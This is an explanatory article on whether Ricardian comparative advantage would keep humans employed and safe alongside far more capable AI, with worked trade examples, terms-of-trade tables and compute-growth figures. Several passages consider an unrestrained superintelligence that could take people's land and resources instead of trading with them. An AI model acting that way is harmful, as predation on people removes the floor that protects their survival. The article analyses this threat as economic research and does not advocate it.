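# Comparative advantage and gains from trade as protection for humans against far more capable AI

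## The argument and the theorem behind it

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo set it out in 1817 to explain trade between countries, and economists have since applied it to firms, households and individual workers. In recent years some writers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that an AI far more capable than any person would still have limited computing power, and that some uses of that power would be more valuable than others. They conclude that the AI would leave some work to people and pay them for it.

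Writers have drawn two conclusions from this. One is that people will keep paid jobs, perhaps good ones, however capable AI becomes. The other is that even an AI that does not care about people at all would do better by trading with them than by killing or robbing them. The conclusions rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

Few economists dispute the theorem. The disagreement is over whether its conditions hold when one party is an AI far more capable than humans, and how much the theorem implies if they do.

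### Ricardo's cloth and wine

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo supposed that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 men for a year to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal can make the same cloth with 90 men and the same wine with 80. Portugal therefore has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can produce more of each than England from the same amount of labour.

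Without trade, each country would be in autarky, meaning it would produce everything for itself. England would need 220 workers to make both goods, and Portugal would need 170. Now suppose England makes the cloth for both countries, Portugal makes the wine for both, and they swap. England gives up cloth that took 100 workers to make and gets wine that would have taken it 120. Portugal gives up wine that took 80 workers and gets cloth that would have taken it 90.

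| | Workers for the cloth | Workers for the wine | Both goods in autarky | Both goods with trade | Workers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 | 200 | 20 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 | 160 | 10 |

The two countries have the same cloth and wine as before, and 30 workers are free to make something else. These savings are the gains from trade, which are whatever each party has beyond what it would have without trade.

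The saving comes from a difference in opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when a resource goes to one use. The 100 English workers who make the cloth could have made about 83% of the wine instead (100 ÷ 120). The 90 workers Portugal would need for the cloth could have made 112.5% of the wine (90 ÷ 80). England gives up less wine to make the cloth, so it has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning a lower opportunity cost, even though it needs more workers than Portugal to make it. Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine, because making the wine means giving up about 89% of the cloth there and 120% in England. Neither country could have the comparative advantage in both goods, because a lower opportunity cost in one means a higher opportunity cost in the other.

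Textbooks usually present the four numbers as the labour needed to make one unit of each good. Morales Meoqui (2010), in *Comparative Advantage and the Labor Theory of Value*, follows a newer interpretation, in which they are the labour needed to make the whole quantities that the two countries exchange. Maneschi (2004), in *The true meaning of David Ricardo's four magic numbers*, showed that on this interpretation each country's gain can be found by subtracting two of the numbers from the other two, as in the table. Portugal compares the labour of making cloth at home with the labour of making the wine it exchanges for cloth, and the labour of English weavers does not affect the comparison. In Morales Meoqui's example, if the cloth took 110 Portuguese workers instead of 90, Portugal would lose its absolute advantage in cloth, but its gain from the same exchange would rise from 10 workers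 to 30.

Ricardo's example assumes that capital and labour seldom move between countries, a condition that later accounts often omit. Within one country, he argued, the produce of 100 people's labour could never exchange for the produce of 80, because capital would move to wherever it earned the most. English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would benefit if the English capital and labour employed on cloth moved to Portugal and wine and cloth were both made there. He thought that this seldom happened because owners fear for property outside their immediate control and dislike leaving home for "a strange government and new laws". Morales Meoqui regards this immobility as the main point of the example and comparative advantage as a corollary of it. On this reading, England keeps its cloth industry because its capital and workers stay in England. No such barrier separates people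 from AI, since the same land, electricity and capital can be used for either.

A comparative advantage is not permanent either. Ricardo considered what would happen if England discovered an easier way to make wine. A modest improvement would end Portugal's exports of wine to England. A large one might lead the countries to swap industries, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth.

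### What the theorem states and what it assumes

The general theorem is that if two parties have different opportunity costs, some exchange between them leaves at least one better off and neither worse off than they would be without trade.

The proof for two goods is short. Party 1 needs c₁ hours to make a unit of cloth and w₁ hours to make a unit of wine; Party 2 needs c₂ and w₂. The opportunity cost of a unit of cloth is therefore c₁/w₁ units of wine for Party 1 and c₂/w₂ for Party 2. Suppose c₁/w₁ is smaller, and set the price of a unit of cloth at p units of wine, where p lies between the two ratios. Party 1 makes one more unit of cloth, giving up c₁/w₁ units of wine, and sells the cloth for p units, which is more. Party 2 buys that cloth instead of making it and uses the c₂ hours saved to make c₂/w₂ units of wine, which is more than the p units it paid. Both parties now have as much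 cloth as before and more wine.

The proof requires that, without trade, each party made some of the good it now buys. If p equals one party's opportunity cost, that party breaks even and the other gets the whole gain, which is why the wording is "at least one better off".

Whether both parties can gain from trade depends only on the ratios. If Party 1 becomes a million times faster at everything, c₁ and w₁ both shrink by a factor of a million and c₁/w₁ does not change. Absolute advantage, however large, therefore cannot by itself rule out an exchange that benefits both sides, which is what has drawn writers on AI to the theorem.

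MIT OpenCourseWare's *International Trade* (2013), a set of class notes, extends the result to any number of countries and goods, with a proof it credits to Paul Samuelson (1939). When a country opens to trade, prices change. If it kept producing what it produced before, it could still afford everything it consumed before at the new prices. If it switches to whatever output is worth most at those prices, it earns at least as much, so it can reach at least its old standard of living. The gain may be zero, for instance when the country cannot usefully rearrange either its production or its consumption.

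The proof has two limits that bear on AI. It compares free trade with autarky, not one trading situation with another, so it doesn't show that people gain more as their trading partner improves. It also treats each country as a single household. With many households, opening to trade is likely to create losers as well as winners. In an example from the MIT notes, a household owns a metal that fetches a high price in autarky. When the country starts trading with another that has plenty of the metal, the price drops and the household may end up poorer. A government could in principle tax the winners and compensate the losers so that nobody ends up worse off than in autarky, but to do this exactly it would have to know what each household consumed before trade began. If we treat humanity as a country that trades with AI, the theorem covers people as a whole, but a worker whose skill AI supplies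 cheaply is in the position of the household with the metal.

The assumptions need the same care. The MIT notes list perfect competition, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and the absence of distortions. They treat labour and the other factors of production as fixed in supply and unable to cross borders. *Ricardian Model Assumptions*, a textbook chapter, adds that goods move between countries at no cost. Beneath these lie five conditions that are easy to overlook, because between two peaceful countries they mostly hold:

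- Both parties go on existing. The theorem compares a party that trades with the same party in autarky, and the party's disappearance is not among the cases.
- Each party keeps its resources. The land, tools and working hours that it had in autarky remain its own.
- Each party may refuse to trade. It can always return to autarky, and for that reason it need not accept an exchange that would leave it worse off.
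- Nobody steals. Producing and exchanging are the only ways of obtaining goods.
- Dealing costs nothing. If finding, instructing and checking a partner used up more than the difference between the two opportunity costs, no price would leave both sides better off.

In *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor describes the third condition as the theorem's assumption that "being left alone is actually an option that both traders have". The contributor notes that the theorem leaves open whether one trader could do even better by killing the other and taking its goods.

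Efficient specialisation does not depend on any of these rights. A ruler who had conquered both England and Portugal would have the same reason to set the English to weaving and the Portuguese to making wine, and would save the same 30 workers. But the ruler would decide who got the benefit. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most. The right to refuse, and secure possession of one's own resources, turn efficient specialisation into a gain for each party.

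### From two countries to people and AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every kind of work people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at every task. Compute is the computing capacity AI systems run on. It gives AI an opportunity cost, because a processor used for one task cannot be used for another at the same time.

An early forum post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, applies Ricardo's example to trade between humans and AI, with energy in place of labour. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. It is 2,000 times more efficient at hamburgers and 500 times more efficient at videos, so it has a large absolute advantage in both. But the AI gives up four hamburgers to make a video, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes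 a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

The full argument about AI needs more than this arithmetic. In the order in which its steps depend on one another, the premises are:

1. AI and people will have different opportunity costs.
2. Where opportunity costs differ, an exchange exists that benefits both sides.
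3. An AI pursuing its own ends will therefore trade with people.
4. People can live on what the trade brings them.
5. The AI does better by trading with people than by taking what they have.

Premise 1 is a claim about the world. Exactly equal ratios across every pair of tasks would be a coincidence, so some difference is easy to grant. But an AI has an opportunity cost only while its time is scarce, and much of the dispute is about how long compute will stay scarce, and relative to what. Premise 2 is Ricardo's theorem, so it depends on the theorem's conditions.

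Premise 3 moves from the existence of a beneficial exchange to a claim about conduct, that the AI will make the exchange. Two parties may never make an exchange that is open to them, because the transaction costs are too high or because one of them has a better use for the same resources. The "therefore" in the premise depends on the assumption that neither obstacle applies.

Premise 4 depends on how much a person gets from trade. A person who trades does no worse than in autarky, but for someone who owns no land and lives by selling labour, autarky may mean starvation. The relevant threshold is the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive, and the theorem does not include it. Premise 5 compares trade with predation, which means taking what others hold or produce without paying for it. Ricardo's model leaves out predation, so this premise needs support from elsewhere.

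### Two conclusions and the people who draw them

In its weak form, the conclusion about work is that people will always have something to sell. This needs the first three premises, which are differing opportunity costs, Ricardo's theorem, and an AI or AI owner willing to trade. The strong form adds that people will earn a decent living, so it also needs the premise that they can live on the proceeds. Those who argue for either form usually don't ask whether AI would rob people, because they picture AI as property. In that picture, firms own the systems, people own the firms, courts enforce contracts, and the willingness to trade depends on what employers find profitable.

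The most widely discussed statement of this position is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics blogger Noah Smith. Smith granted that AI might become better than people at every conceivable task, but argued that people could still have well-paid work so long as some limit applies to AI and not to them. When he republished the post in 2026, he complained that readers had mistaken a claim about what is possible for a guarantee. He also says his argument assumes that people own AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might one day demand to own itself.

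David Deming, an economist and the dean of Harvard College, has since made a version of the case. In a 2026 episode of his podcast The Context Window, he argued that even superintelligence would not end human work. He credits Samuelson with the remark that comparative advantage is true but not trivial. Deming's "friendly adversary" on the question, the researcher Tom Cunningham, doubts that the principle holds for AI that is free and can be copied without limit.

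A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib begins with a weaver's workshop in Lancashire in the 1800s. The master weaver does everything faster than the apprentice, including winding bobbins, but the apprentice winds them because each hour the master spends on bobbins is an hour away from the loom. In the article's analogy, AI's limited compute corresponds to the master's limited time.

For the essayist David Oks, the question is whether adding a person to a production process can increase or improve its output, and AI being better at each separate task does not settle that. Daigle's *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* quotes Oks's 2026 essay at length.

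Most reservations among writers on work concern the premise that people can live on what they earn. The Econlib article concedes that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the benefits. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* (2026), which Seyed M. Hosseini co-wrote, argues that Ricardian trade could keep everyone employed beside an AI that is better at everything. It adds that wages might be extremely low, and that the benefits of hiring people must exceed the cost of integrating them into the work. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, wrote that comparative advantage guarantees a person work but not enough to eat. The post's author agreed, and called the case for good wages plausible and historically supported but "not a mathematical deduction". A critic of Oks goes further in *Why I'm Worried About Job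 Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, arguing that his framework allows for people to keep a comparative advantage in a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of present wages.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms form out of human and AI workers. It concludes that people can remain cost-effective beside more capable AI if their wages reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of compute, and if those wages still cover what they could get elsewhere.

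The conclusion about safety concerns a different kind of AI, one that acts on its own ends and that no owner or court can restrain. In a thought experiment from forum discussions, a superintelligence wants only to compute prime numbers. Its power plants need maintenance, and any processor it assigned to that work would not be computing primes. According to the argument, it would do better to leave the plants to people and pay them in things they want, such as food and medicine. It would then keep people alive without caring about them, because it gains from the trade, just as Portugal gains from buying English cloth.

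To show that trade would protect humans when no law stops the AI from taking their property, the argument needs the premise that the AI does better by trading than by taking. It also needs the premise that people would earn enough to live on, unless they have kept enough land and tools to support themselves without the AI. People without that land and those tools would starve if the AI paid them too little, even if it never stole from them.

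*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* noted that some had seen Ricardo's idea "as a reason to trust powerful AIs", a conclusion that has circulated mostly in forum posts. This conclusion's best-known critic, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that people's labour may be worth less to a superintelligence than the resources they occupy. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more hopeful, but does not rely on Ricardo. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, he uses economic models of predation to argue that an acquisitive superintelligence would, under fairly weak conditions, refrain from taking everything.

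## How the gains are divided when one side is far more productive

How much people would get from trading with AI depends on the terms of trade, the rate at which one party's goods exchange for the other's. Ricardo's theorem fixes only a range for that rate, between the two parties' opportunity costs.

John Stuart Mill's *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations* (1844) took up how the gain from trade is divided, a question Ricardo had left open. In Mill's example, 10 yards of cloth take as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England and as much as 20 yards in Germany. The cloth can therefore exchange for anything from 15 to 20 yards of linen. Germany gets the whole gain at 15, and England gets it at 20. At 18, England gets 3 yards more linen than it could have made with the same labour, and Germany gives up 2 yards less than if it had made the cloth itself.

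Within the range, demand sets the rate. Suppose it starts at 17 yards of linen per lot of cloth, and Germany wants 1,000 lots at that price, but England wants only enough linen to pay for 800. German buyers will then offer more linen. At 18 yards, Germany may want only 900 lots and England may be willing to take the linen that pays for 900, so the rate settles there. Mill thought no rule could predict where it would settle, because it depends on what consumers on each side happen to want. In an extreme case he described, Germany wants a fixed quantity of cloth and would not buy more at any price. England then has to keep cutting the price of its cloth to get the linen it wants, and may end up with almost none of the gain.

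Mill's two countries are of roughly similar size. When one side is much larger, size largely settles the matter.

### Meals and components

Suppose that in an hour a person can make 2 meals or 1 electronic component, and an AI can make 100 meals or 1,000 components. The AI is 50 times as productive at meals and 1,000 times as productive at components. To make one more meal, the person gives up half a component and the AI gives up 10. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in meals, and the price of a meal must lie between half a component and 10 components. At the lower price, an hour of the person's cooking buys 1 component, which the person could have made anyway. At the higher price, it buys 20.

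The price depends on how much AI there is. Suppose that people and the AI economy (the AI systems and whoever owns them) each spend half their income on meals and half on components. *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson 2004) takes this assumption from Mill. "Meals" can stand for anything the AI economy uses that people are comparatively good at making. If it used no such goods, there would be no trade. The prices are then as follows.

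| AI-hours for every 1,000 hours of human work | Price of a meal, in components | What a person's hour buys, in components | What an AI-hour buys, in meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0.5 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 200 |
| 20 or more | 10 | 20 | 100 |

When AI is very scarce, people still make some components, so the price of a meal stays at their opportunity cost and the AI economy gets the whole gain from trade. As the quantity of AI grows, components become plentiful and the price of a meal rises. It stops rising at 10 components, because above that the AI economy would do better to make its own meals. Beyond 20 AI-hours for every 1,000 human hours, people cannot make enough meals for the AI economy even if they make nothing else, so the AI makes both goods.

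Textbooks call this the large-country case. Deardorff (2007), in *The Ricardian Model*, explains that when one country is too small to meet the demand for its export, only that country specialises. The larger country produces both goods, its pre-trade prices become the world prices, and it neither gains nor loses from trade. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AI as a large country of this kind and rejects the idea that comparative advantage requires both sides to specialise completely.

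The smaller partner therefore takes the whole gain, less the small margin the AI economy would need before it bought meals instead of making them. Samuelson considers this counterintuitive but true, and notes that if China's population shrank relative to the United States', income per head in China would rise and the American gain from trade would fall. In the example, the person's hour buys 20 components instead of 1, and the AI breaks even.

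A large share of the gain can still be a small amount. The person gains 19 components an hour, which the AI can make in about 68 seconds. An AI that only breaks even has no reason of its own to keep trading. This weakens the argument that trade would protect people, which relies on the AI gaining from their work.

The result also depends on competition. The price of a meal rises to 10 components because many buyers in the AI economy, who would otherwise give up 10 components to make a meal themselves, bid against one another for meals made by people. A single AI that bought all the meals could offer 0.6 components for each. A person would still do slightly better by accepting, since selling 2 meals would bring in 1.2 components and the same work could otherwise make only 1. The AI would then keep 18.8 of the 19 components gained. So if firms compete to use AI, people may receive nearly all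 the gain, while the AI economy would have little to lose if the trade ended. A lone superintelligence would have something to lose, but it could keep people close to what they would have without the trade. Even then, the trade would save it no more than about a minute of its own time for each hour that a person works.

### When the AI improves

Now suppose the AI becomes ten times better at both goods, making 1,000 meals or 10,000 components in an hour. It still gives up 10 components to make a meal, so the price doesn't change. The person's hour still buys 20 components, and the person gets no benefit from the AI's progress. The AI now makes those 20 components in 1/500 of an hour instead of 1/50, so the person's pay is worth a tenth as much AI time. The most that anyone could gain from an hour of the person's work also falls, to about 7 seconds of AI time.

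The outcome changes if the AI improves only at meals. If it can make 2,000 meals or, as before, 1,000 components an hour, it gives up half a component to make a meal, the same as the person does. The price of a meal drops from 10 components to 0.5. An hour of the person's cooking now buys 1 component, which the person could make in an hour without trading, so the person no longer gains from trade despite cooking as well as before.

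Samuelson gave an example of the same kind of loss for the United States and China. Each American worker can make 2 units of one good or 0.5 units of another, and each Chinese worker can make 0.05 or 0.2. America exports the first good, China exports the second, and trade doubles income per head in both countries. Then each Chinese worker becomes able to make 0.8 units of the first good. Workers in both countries can now make four times as much of the first good as of the second, so there is no reason to trade, and American income per head falls by half, to its level without trade.

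Samuelson called this example overdramatic and added a milder one with three goods, in which China doubles its productivity in a good that both countries had been making. Trade continues, but the United States loses about 21% of its income per head. In both examples, the loser is the richer country, whose workers are more productive and whose own productivity has not changed. It loses because the other country becomes more productive in a good that the richer country had been making.

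If the AI kept improving at meals, the gain from trade would return. At 4,000 meals and 1,000 components an hour, the AI would give up 4 meals to make a component, while the person would give up only 2. The person would then do best to make components and sell each one for 4 meals. Ricardo described the same switch between industries for England and Portugal, but it helps only people who can change trades.

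### Three meanings of collapsing terms of trade

A worry that AI will make people's terms of trade collapse can be about the price of one good in another, the price of human time in AI time, or the price of human time in food. Viner's *Studies in the Theory of International Trade* distinguishes similar measures for countries. Commodity terms of trade compare export prices with import prices. Double factoral terms measure how much of one country's labour exchanges for a unit of the other's through the goods they trade. Single factoral terms measure how much a country can import for a unit of its own labour, which is the price of human time in food if the import is food.

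The table gives all three for the AI at the start and after each of three possible improvements. In each case the AI economy is large enough to set the price. The last column is for a person who has no kitchen, or no land or fuel to supply one, and can make only components.

| What an AI-hour makes | Price of a meal, in components | A cook's hour, in components | A cook's hour, in AI time | A component maker's hour, in meals |
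|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 meals or 1,000 components | 10 | 20 | 1/50 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 meals or 10,000 components | 10 | 20 | 1/500 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 meals or 1,000 components | 0.5 | 1 | 1/1,000 | 2 |
| 100 meals or 10,000 components | 100 | 200 | 1/50 | 0.01 |

A fall in a good's relative price need not hurt the people who sell it if they also produce more of it per hour. Suppose the AI doubles its output of meals to 200 an hour, which halves the price of a meal to 5 components, while better equipment lets a person cook 4 meals an hour instead of 2. An hour of the person's work still buys 20 components, and it now buys twice as many meals. In another of Samuelson's examples, China quadruples its productivity in the good it exports. The price of that good falls to a quarter of its previous level, and Chinese income per head doubles.

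He also gives a version in which buyers want little more of the good when it gets cheaper. The price falls to a sixteenth of its earlier level, and China ends up poorer than it was before its invention. People trading with a very large AI economy would avoid this, because the AI's own costs set the price and extra human output cannot push it down.

The price of human time, measured in AI time, falls toward zero as AI improves. On Restrepo's account, this price also sets wages, because people earn the value of the compute their work saves. In the example, an hour of cooking saves 1/50 of an AI-hour. But a fall in this price does not by itself make anyone poorer. Viner considered a country whose exports cost the same to make and buy the same imports as before, while productivity changes abroad. He wrote that the resulting change in the double factoral terms of trade has "no welfare significance"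 for that country. He also doubted that a country should care much about its share of the total gain, especially if it could raise that share only by receiving less. The price in AI time would start to matter if people had to bid against AI for the same land or energy, because AI's higher earnings would raise the rent.

Whether people survive depends on how much food an hour of their work buys. At the start, the component maker needs ten hours to earn a meal, and so cannot live on this work. If the AI then becomes ten times better at components alone, the component maker needs a hundred hours to earn a meal, while an hour of the cook's work buys 200 components, up from 20. If the AI improves at meals instead, the component maker's earnings rise from a tenth of a meal an hour to 2 meals, and the cook loses the gain from trade.

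In Deardorff's account, if a large country becomes worse at making the good it imports, the price of that good rises and its trading partner gains. By the same reasoning, the partner loses if the large country becomes better at making that good. People therefore gain when AI improves at making what they buy and lose when it improves at making what they sell. If AI improves equally at everything, the component maker still earns a tenth of a meal an hour, however easy food becomes for the AI to produce.

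### Autarky as a floor

In every row of the table, an hour of the cook's work yields at least the 2 meals or 1 component it would yield without trade, because the cook can refuse any worse offer and go back to making both goods. Trade alone therefore cannot leave a person worse off than making everything themselves, no matter how productive the other side is.

The protection lasts only while the person keeps the land, tools and energy that self-sufficiency requires. The Ricardian model leaves out this condition because labour is its only primary input, which Deardorff considers one of its essential features. A worker in the model can always go back to self-sufficiency because it takes only working hours. A real cook also needs a kitchen, fuel and the produce of some land, and might sell these, lose them when the rent rises, or have them seized. The component maker in the table has already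 lost them, so the most that trade guarantees this person is what someone can produce without them, which can be less than it takes to stay alive.

The floor also doesn't protect what people earn now. In the same example before AI, some people cook and others make components. An hour of work produces 2 meals or 1 component, and a component exchanges for 2 meals, so both jobs earn the same. When a large AI economy arrives, a component buys only a tenth of a meal. Component makers who can switch to cooking still earn 2 meals an hour. The rest lose 95% of their income in food, while the cooks can buy twenty times as many components as before.

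People as a group are better off, and the cooks could compensate the component makers and still be better off themselves. Samuelson treated all the workers in each country as alike. He called this his most important omission and thought that the differences between workers strengthened his warning. But he asked why anyone should accept the argument that winners could compensate losers when there is no evidence that they have done so or will.

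The component makers could not simply return to their old trade with the cooks, either. A cook can sell 2 meals to the AI economy for 20 components, while a component maker can still offer only 1. A cook who accepted the component maker's offer would give up 19 components for every hour of work. The pre-AI human economy would remain available to people without land only if enough people with land accepted that loss.

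## Scarce computing power and the value of human work

How much an hour of human work buys depends on how much AI there is and what AI could earn doing other work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith argues that AI's time could stay expensive enough to leave people with well-paid work, as long as something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

### The investor and the secretary

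Smith begins with a venture capitalist, Marc, who types faster than anyone he could hire. Marc hires a secretary anyway, because each hour he spent typing would take an hour away from making deals, which is worth far more. The secretary is worse than Marc at every task in the firm and still earns a wage. Smith took the example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook, and Mankiw had taken it from Samuelson.

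The secretary has a job because there is only one Marc and his day has a fixed number of hours. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint and argues that compute is a similar constraint on AI, because AI runs on it and human brains and muscles do not. Energy is not specific to AI, because people need it too. The number of chips is finite at any moment, however many the world builds, so someone has to choose what to use them for.

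In his example, a gigaflop of compute (a billion operations a second) produces $1,000 of value when an AI uses it to act as a doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The same gigaflop would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment gives up $1,000 of value. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200, so the human keeps the job even though the AI is five times as good at it.

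Some readers objected that compute will become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels have. Smith replied that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which pushes up the price of whatever AI does best. As that price rises, AI's owners give up more by using it for anything else, so its opportunity cost keeps rising even if the cost of running it falls almost to nothing. He added that if income per head reached $10 million a year, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

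### An AI is not a party of fixed size

If Marc could copy himself for less than a secretary's wage, the copy would do the typing. He cannot, but critics of Smith's argument point out that anyone with another chip can run another copy of an AI, so the AI's capacity for work grows whenever a task pays more than the chip costs.

AI's opportunity cost stays at the example's $2,000 only while there are too few gigaflops to fill every job that pays $2,000. Suppose that providing another gigaflop for an hour costs $50. Whoever provides it makes $1,950 on an engineering job, so investors keep building. When the engineering jobs run out, the next gigaflop goes into medicine, where it still earns far more than it costs. Building stops when the least valuable job that AI does pays only $50. AI's opportunity cost is then also $50, because one more gigaflop could earn only that much.

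The table shows how this affects the human doctor if AI medicine is a perfect substitute for human medicine. This means that AI can replace human medicine in every use at a constant rate, here one gigaflop-hour for every five human hours.

| Price of a gigaflop for an hour | Does AI see patients? | Most a human doctor can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | No | $200 |
| $1,000 | Breaks even | $200 |
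| $500 | Yes | $100 |
| $50 | Yes | $10 |
| $5 | Yes | $1 |

Smith is right that the opportunity cost never reaches zero, since even the doctor in the last row has something to sell. But for people to be paid well, demand for AI would have to stay ahead of supply for as long as they live on their wages. The $2,000 appointment also depends on having patients who cannot get the same treatment from an AI for less, or who don't want to.

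Smith's defence is that turning energy into compute is expensive and hard. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he infers that the rising cost comes from bottlenecks that affect only compute. But a more expensive factory does not make computing more expensive if it produces enough extra computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared Nvidia's GB300 chip with the P100 of 2016. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times as cost-effective.

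Some bottlenecks of the kind Smith describes exist today. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and an advanced form of packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of both, by value, in 2025. People don't need either for their own work, so a shortage limits AI but not human workers.

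Investment can relieve a shortage of that kind. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that orders for its AI chips could reach at least $1 trillion through 2027, twice his earlier projection. Small (2026), in *Nvidia Says AI Chip Orders Could Hit At Least $1 Trillion*, attributes the increase to the industry's shift from training AI models to using them for productive work. This supports Smith's claim that more useful AI attracts more demand. The orders also pay for more chips, which is the response his critics expect.

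In his 2026 clarifications, Smith names two possible limits on AI, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use, and says that both amount to limiting data centres. He now reads his own post as a case for some legal limit, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. On this reading, if the market did not keep AI scarce, good wages would depend on governments doing so.

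### How many AI agents, and at what price

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open models. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Because memory is the bottleneck, they used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips it could supply. They expect the agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. Some of the chips may come into use later because data centres take time to build.

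The estimate counts how many agents the hardware could run, not how many workers it could replace. An agent may fail at a job or need a person to check its work. The estimate does show how much the supply of AI could change within a few years, while the supply of people stays nearly constant.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the global stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s in January 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because newer chips also move data faster.

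Total AI chip capacity grew 4.2 to 5.1 times (90% range) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on Li's figures. The report adds that Epoch expects slower growth. The step from the H200 chip to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, and Epoch expects the next step to multiply it by about 2.2. In one test on a real model, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput.

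The price of AI work has fallen faster than the number of chips has grown. Emberson and his colleague David Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. That is a factor of about 13 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on a different set of tests. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

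If the price of AI medical appointments fell by the factor of 13 each year, one that cost $1,000 would cost $77 after a year and $6 after two. A human doctor who did a fifth as much could charge about $15 after a year and just over $1 after two. Prices in medicine may well not follow those on the tests. These figures also measure the price of a fixed level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent progress at the frontier came from more expensive models. Work that only the newest models can do may therefore stay costly for a while after AI can first do it.

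### Restrepo's model

Restrepo models an economy in which compute grows without limit, so he does not need Smith's condition. For any kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour on that work, Q is the compute on it, and α is the compute it takes to do what one person does in a unit of time. If no computer can do the work, α is infinite. AGI, in the model, means that α has become finite for every kind of work. It does not follow that AI does everything. Replacing a person may take so much compute that it is better used elsewhere.

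To illustrate the model, suppose the economy produces only dinners, and each dinner needs one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine. A person can make either in an hour, and there are 1,000 hours of human work. An AI needs 10 units of compute to make a loaf and 100 to make a bottle. Without AI, people make 500 loaves and 500 bottles, and an hour of work earns half a dinner.

| Units of compute | Dinners | Pay for an hour of work, in dinners | Workers' share of income |
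|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 750 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 20,000 | 1,091 | 0.91 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100,000,000 | 910,000 | 0.91 | 0.1% |

People have the comparative advantage in wine, because the AI gives up ten loaves to make a bottle and a person gives up only one. At first the AI makes only bread. But 1,000 hours of human work produce only 1,000 bottles, so output would stop at 1,000 dinners if the AI never made wine. Once there is enough compute, the AI makes wine as well. In slides for a talk on the model, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo used the same two goods and asked what good a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be.

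Bread and wine are both bottleneck work in this economy. Restrepo defines work as a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work or its value also grows without limit. His likely examples include energy production, food, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of the work and its value stay bounded. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics may be supplementary.

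His proof that AI eventually does all bottleneck work follows from the definition of such work. Compute keeps growing and can do every kind of work, so output grows without limit. If only people did some piece of bottleneck work, the limited number of people would limit the amount done, and its value would rise without limit. Using compute for it would eventually become worthwhile. Only supplementary work can therefore stay exclusively human, though people may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, as they do in the example.

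Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, output becomes linear in compute. If there is no supplementary work, it is

Y = A × (Q + C)

where Q is now the total amount of compute, C is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output that a unit of compute produces. In the example, 110 units of compute make one dinner, so A is 1/110. An hour spent making wine saves 100 units of compute, which would have produced 100/110 of a dinner. The worker therefore earns 0.91 of a dinner. Before AGI, workers and machines multiplied each other's output. Now a worker counts as 100 extra units of compute.

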